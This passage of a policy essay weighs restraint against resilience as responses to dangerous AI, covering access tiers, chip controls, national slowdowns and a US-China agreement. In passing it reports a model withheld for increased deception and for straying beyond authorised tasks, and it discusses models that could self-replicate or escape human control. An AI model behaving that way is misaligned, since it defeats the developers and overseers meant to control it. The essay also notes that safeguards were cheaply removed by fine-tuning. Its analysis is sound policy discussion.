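Still, he and others would leave most weaker models alone, because the drawbacks of controlling them would outweigh the benefits. Willison notes that Anthropic says it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Toh and Jain would allow open weights and anonymous use for models meant for learning, and ask users of stronger research models to register. They would let only vetted organisations use frontier models, with access that is recorded and can be revoked. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes tying openness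 to demonstrated safety. It found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when developers should publish an advanced model's weights.

A limit like this needs a definition of the frontier. As with compute thresholds, a rule for the best models of the day soon stops covering last year's dangerous model. A rule based on what a model can do, which is mostly what Toh and Jain propose, covers more and cheaper models each year, so it stops being a frontier rule. Supporters can reply that defenders will have prepared by the time a dangerous capability becomes common, so it will no longer need restricting. The case for frontier restraint then depends on the same defences that its critics want to build instead.

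### Resilience in place of restraint

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that resilience, the ability to withstand harm and adapt to it, should be the main approach to catastrophic risks from AI. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) objects mainly to measures that act on anticipated harm, restrict companies that haven't caused it, and bypass the normal process of making law.

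Hardly anyone in this debate opposes every kind of restraint. Kapoor and Narayanan call chip export controls a modest intervention and think that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. Toner, who also favours resilience, sees value in companies keeping new frontier models private for a while. But they oppose relying on restraint, especially for longer than a couple of years.

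They argue first that restraint binds only those who comply. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that if governments restrict open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative, users will turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and informal channels that nobody monitors. He cites a US prosecution of a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months, and a Gartner survey in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

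The survey is weak support, since office workers who paste reports into forbidden chatbots are a poor guide to how terrorists would behave. The smuggling case is better evidence, but smuggled chips are only a small share of the world's total. A rule can also work even if some people break it. Frontier developers are large companies with assets, known addresses and lawyers, and the attackers most delayed by withholding models are those who would never steal or train one themselves.

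Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restraint buys very little time. They put the gap between the frontier and publicly available capabilities at a few months at most. Most published measurements of the gap are a little longer, but none is as long as several years. Toner imagines a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks trying to keep a fixed level of AI capability rare would likewise mean monitoring more and more people.

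Supporters of restraint can accept this. A delay of a few months is worth having if someone uses the time, and Toner proposes using it. The disagreement is over how much to give up for each extra month. If patching hospitals' computers takes three months, a government gains a great deal by extending a two-month delay to four months, but much less by adding two months to a two-year delay.

The critics also fear concentrated power. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that a government serious about stopping the spread of dangerous capabilities would have to license models, restrict open weights and perhaps limit researchers' travel. Each new technology with dangerous uses would then be a candidate for the same restrictions. They compare this with the failed American attempt to control encryption, a technology that later became the basis of online banking and shopping.

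Gomes is concerned about countries that can't build frontier models. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those have regions with the graphics chips used for AI. The United States and China together have 49 such regions, nearly as many as the 52 in the rest of the world. A country without chips can download a small open-weight model and adapt it to its own language and laws. If governments stopped the release of such models, that country would have to send its data to a foreign company or do without.

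Unrestricted development also concentrates power. A country that can download a model can't necessarily train one, as Gomes acknowledges, and it depends on a foreign company continuing to publish models. The companies at the frontier would also become richer and more influential if nobody restrained them. Open release only partly addresses this concentration, because it spreads the use of AI more widely than its production. Gomes would keep open release and put safeguards in the chips, so that others could verify what the chips were running. Whoever controlled those safeguards would also have a good deal of power.

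Limits on access could weaken defenders as well as attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan point to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to find the ones that break it. For years, fuzzers have found flaws faster than any human can, and anyone can download them. Defenders benefited more than attackers because they had better access to the systems they were testing. The International Center for Law & Economics similarly warns that too much emphasis on preventing AI's spread could weaken American security.

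But unlike a fuzzer, which only finds flaws, an AI agent can also write the attack and carry it out. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were rough, with 15-year-olds able to bring down leading shopping sites when viruses and worms first spread across the internet. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be in real danger this time. Restraint can also be selective, since a developer can give defenders a model months before others get it.

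The alternative they recommend would take a lot of money and effort. AI could search for weaknesses in the software of hospitals and power companies, and governments could pay people who report flaws. Companies that make DNA to order could screen customers' requests. Toner adds stockpiles of protective equipment, better monitoring of disease and work on vaccines that protect against many viruses. Most of these measures would help whether or not the attack involved AI, and they would still work after someone published a model's weights.

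Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge why governments haven't done more to build resilience. Congress has to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals and town councils have to act on the advice. Ordering a few AI companies to stop is much simpler. This is awkward for their case, because governments would carry out restraint imperfectly but have mostly failed to build resilience. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes both, with one half on duties for frontier developers and the other on investment in society's defences.

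### AI-assisted attacks as a test of resilience

Cyberattacks in late 2026 give some evidence of how well existing defences cope. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The centre found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but otherwise not new, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

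This supports Kapoor and Narayanan on one important point, because the defences that worked against human attackers apparently still work when attackers use AI. It would also be hard to stop the attacks by restricting open weights alone, because some attackers were buying access to hosted models.

There is less reason for optimism about whether people will put the defences in place. Security agencies have recommended prompt updates and careful control of passwords for decades, yet the attacks rose, presumably because many organisations still don't follow the advice. Organisations also need to install updates faster than before. Once GLM-5.3 could turn a published Firefox fix into a working attack for about $1,000, an organisation that took a month to install updates was in more danger than it had been a year earlier.

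The centre had not seen a new kind of attack when it wrote its report, so the report doesn't show how defences would perform against one. It covers cyberattacks, in which a defender can repair a flaw by sending out an update. Nobody can update people's immune systems in the same way, so a good record in computer security would be weak evidence about a pandemic. It would also be weak evidence about AI that escapes human control. Toner doubts that society can adapt to such AI as it has adapted to dangerous tools, and she excludes that risk from her argument.

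### Acting before a dangerous model exists

Barnett argues that once someone has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, nobody can verify that every copy is gone, and a few chips may be enough to run it. He concludes that governments must be able to prevent such training, which means limiting large training runs, tracking chips and restricting some research.

He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could directly cause a catastrophe, if it could substantially help develop such a model, or if someone could modify it to do either. This broad definition makes sense if the aim is to stop in time, but it creates a problem for his plan, which would let people keep using existing models on the assumption that none is catastrophically dangerous. AI already does much of the work that has sped up Anthropic's research. If current models help enough to meet the definition, governments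 would have to monitor ordinary inference from the start, and the regime would be far more intrusive than the one he describes.

Barnett identifies fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and judges how easily they could recover it in each case.

| Can governments reverse it? | Development |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better training methods keep reducing the compute needed |
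| Almost impossible | New kinds of AI, or heavier use of inference, make training limits less useful |
| Almost impossible | Someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model |
| Almost impossible | Someone releases such a model |
| Almost impossible | Someone releases a model that can survive and spread on its own |
| Difficult | Governments lose track of existing chips |
| Difficult | Governments lose track of new chip production |
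| Difficult | Developers learn to train dangerous models across many small sites |
| Difficult | Limits on research fail |
| Difficult | Society comes to depend on AI, or the public strongly supports it |
| Difficult | War or shifting alliances make an agreement harder |
| Reversible | Someone finds ways to defeat the monitoring of chips |
| Reversible | AI companies gain political influence |
| Reversible | States refuse international inspections |
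| Reversible | Governments fail to deter or punish violations |

These are one researcher's judgements, but they follow a sensible pattern. Everything he rates almost impossible to reverse involves knowledge or software, which people can copy. Chips are physical objects, so a government that lost track of them could in principle find them again. The first two developments in the table are already happening, so early action could slow but not prevent them.

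Some developments make others worse. If governments lose track of chips, for example, better methods for training across many sites become more dangerous, because there are more unmonitored chips to use. Governments also can't identify a clear point at which their options run out, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can reliably tell before training what a model will be able to do. Barnett therefore recommends acting early.

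One objection is that this reasoning could justify drastic measures at almost any time. People could have said in 2020 that a point of no return might be close, and they would have been wrong. Barnett replies that his immediate recommendations would not halt anything. Under them, the location of new chips would have to be verifiable, developers would report their models' capabilities and their stocks of chips, and governments would allow exports of chipmaking equipment only to countries likely to accept inspections later. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* similarly want the ability to slow down if that becomes necessary.

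Even these early steps have drawbacks. Barnett suggests limiting direct sales of chips to small buyers, who would use cloud services instead. Most of the world's cloud regions with AI chips are in a few countries, so this would deepen the dependence that Gomes wants to reduce. A small African university might be able to use the same chips, but someone abroad could cut off its access.

The larger fear is that controls on chips would create a power that nobody could later remove. Millions of people use the same chips for ordinary work, so an inspector looking for dangerous computing may have to learn a lot about what those people are doing. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would greatly expand international authority over AI, but argue that governments would need much more invasive measures if they waited until dangerous models existed.

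Waiting would probably lead to harsher controls, but acting early doesn't keep them mild for good. As the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, inspectors have to watch smaller clusters. Restrictions on research would slow that fall, but they are the part of the plan most likely to conflict with free speech and the hardest to enforce against small groups. Wider restraint is therefore easier to justify as a way to gain several years than as a permanent arrangement.

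Barnett and his colleagues also describe a simpler plan in which the world stops making new AI chips. They suggest that this might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without controls on existing chips or on research. Chip factories are so large and fragile that rival governments could easily check whether they were running. But the estimate of decades seems optimistic. If the compute needed for a given capability falls only 1.9-fold a year, roughly the slow rate that a cap might produce, a fixed stock of chips could do about 600 times as much after ten years. The plan would work for decades only if dangerous AI needed enormously more compute than existing chips provide.

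Any of these plans needs someone to enforce it. Barnett thinks governments might have to use force to disrupt a violator's AI programme in an extreme case, and that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably be worried enough to use it. But a leader might accept slower progress at home and still refuse to attack a country with nuclear weapons.

### One company holds back alone

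In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) describes more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

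Anthropic has held back too. In April, it declined to release its Mythos model publicly because it considered the model too good at finding software flaws. It now waits 14 days after training a model before letting that model do research on improving later ones. Stanton reports that Anthropic also delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment.

These decisions dealt with different dangers. Astra's reported faults were specific to Astra, so OpenAI could protect its customers from them whatever its competitors did. Mythos was dangerous because of a skill that other companies were also developing, so withholding it helped only until one of them released something similar. The argument that restraint binds only the company that complies therefore applies much better to Mythos than to Astra.

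Amodei thinks that one company's restraint can spread. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This may work for practices that are easy to adopt. A competitor seems less likely to give up a two-month lead to impress job applicants, and Amodei wants a law because a single company that doesn't cooperate could put the public at risk. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that AI leaders also think no company can slow down alone without falling behind.

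Barnett thinks cancelling a release comes too late if the model is catastrophically dangerous. Its weights still exist, employees may still be using it, and a thief could copy it. If training is delayed, the model doesn't exist yet, and Anthropic's two-month delay is a very small example of this. Another developer could use up the time gained without knowing about the delay.

### One country holds back

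The United States has already restrained some models by government order. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials found that it had similar capabilities. So a government can restrict what the leading companies in its territory offer to customers, at least for a few weeks, although the suspension didn't remove the weights from Anthropic's computers.

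A longer national slowdown uses up the country's lead. Suppose American developers are six months ahead of Chinese ones and slow to half their usual pace, while the Chinese developers don't slow down. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after a year. By then American developers have made only six months of progress, so the frontier is six months behind where it would have been. If they slow by only a quarter, the lead lasts two years, but the delay is still six months. A country acting alone can delay the frontier by about as much as its lead, however gradually it does so.

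Amodei's year or two would take two to four times that lead, which is why he insists on keeping China short of chips. If chip controls held Chinese developers to three-quarters of their usual pace, an American slowdown to half speed could last two years and delay the frontier by one year. Followers may slow down anyway when they have no newer American models to learn from, so these figures could be too low. But if the controls fail or China's chip production improves quickly, the United States would have to give up either its lead or the slowdown.

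Those who prefer resilience would say that the same six months are better spent on defences, but the American government could do both. Barnett's more basic objection is that a dangerous model trained in any country threatens all the others, so restraint in one country would only affect who trains it.

### The United States and China agree

An agreement between the two governments would cover nearly every developer within a year of the frontier. Dean Ball of OpenAI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the two countries would be enough to begin with, since many others would follow. The conditions for frontier restraint would then mostly hold. There would be few parties, the largest data centres would be visible, and neither country would fall behind by slowing down.

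The two governments have taken only small steps so far. The White House has announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Since 2019, Brookings and Tsinghua University have held unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts, and some of them have examined whether the two countries could work together to prevent terrorists and other non-state actors from misusing AI. That might be an easier subject than the pace of development, because neither government gains when a criminal group acquires a dangerous model.

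To slow the frontier, each government would have to be confident that the other wasn't training in secret. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union allowed inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Those inspectors counted missiles, which, unlike AI models, can't be copied. AI inspectors would also want to enter military data centres, where both countries keep secrets unrelated to AI. Barnett doesn't expect leaders to accept such inspections today, but thinks they might if they saw the alternative as a race to catastrophe.

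Other countries would matter more over time. Outside China and the five largest American owners, the world had roughly 4.4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Many of those also belong to American companies, but a third country would need only about 100,000 to train a model near today's frontier. The United States and China could probably work together to prevent a third country from doing so for some years, since both influence the chip supply and would share a reason to use that influence.

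An agreement would do little about capabilities that had already spread. People would still have the open-weight models they had downloaded, and the hospitals Kapoor and Narayanan discuss would still need better software. But the agreement would give those hospitals more time before the next jump in attackers' skills, and restraint and resilience help each other most in this case.

### The dangerous capability needs little compute

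Restraint only at the frontier works worst if someone can train a dangerous model below the limit. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. At the prices used earlier, that much compute costs about $19 million. A company could stay just below this threshold, avoid the strictest duties and still train a model that would have been near the frontier a few years ago.

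How long a cap on training delays a capability depends on how much computation the capability requires at first. Suppose it first takes 10²⁶ operations, and the world has capped training at 10²⁴. Developers would need a hundredfold gain in efficiency to reach it legally, which would take about four years at a threefold gain each year, or two years at a tenfold gain. Governments could use that time to prepare, although they might not know exactly what to prepare for. If the capability takes only 10²³ operations from the start, the cap would not delay it.

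Someone can also make a permitted model dangerous with almost no further training. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safeguards with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. They did this to an open model and also to a closed one, through a service that lets customers adapt it. European guidelines place the full duties of a developer on someone who modifies a model significantly, but a 20-cent change is far too small to count. A limit on training compute can keep the original model from becoming too capable, but people could still weaken the safeguards of any capable model the limit allows.

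Wider restraint does somewhat better because it would also cover research and smaller clusters, but it eventually meets the same difficulty. Barnett and colleagues hope that governments could leave consumer computers alone, but accept that governments might have to monitor them if dangerous work took very little compute. They judge that the monitoring technology is not ready. Even if it were, few democracies would accept the surveillance needed to inspect every gaming computer.

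That leaves resilience as the defence against misuse, and the critics of restraint are right that a country that had neglected its defences would be in serious trouble. Better-protected hospitals and screening of DNA orders would also reduce some of the damage from a model that could escape human control, but nobody has shown that they would be enough.
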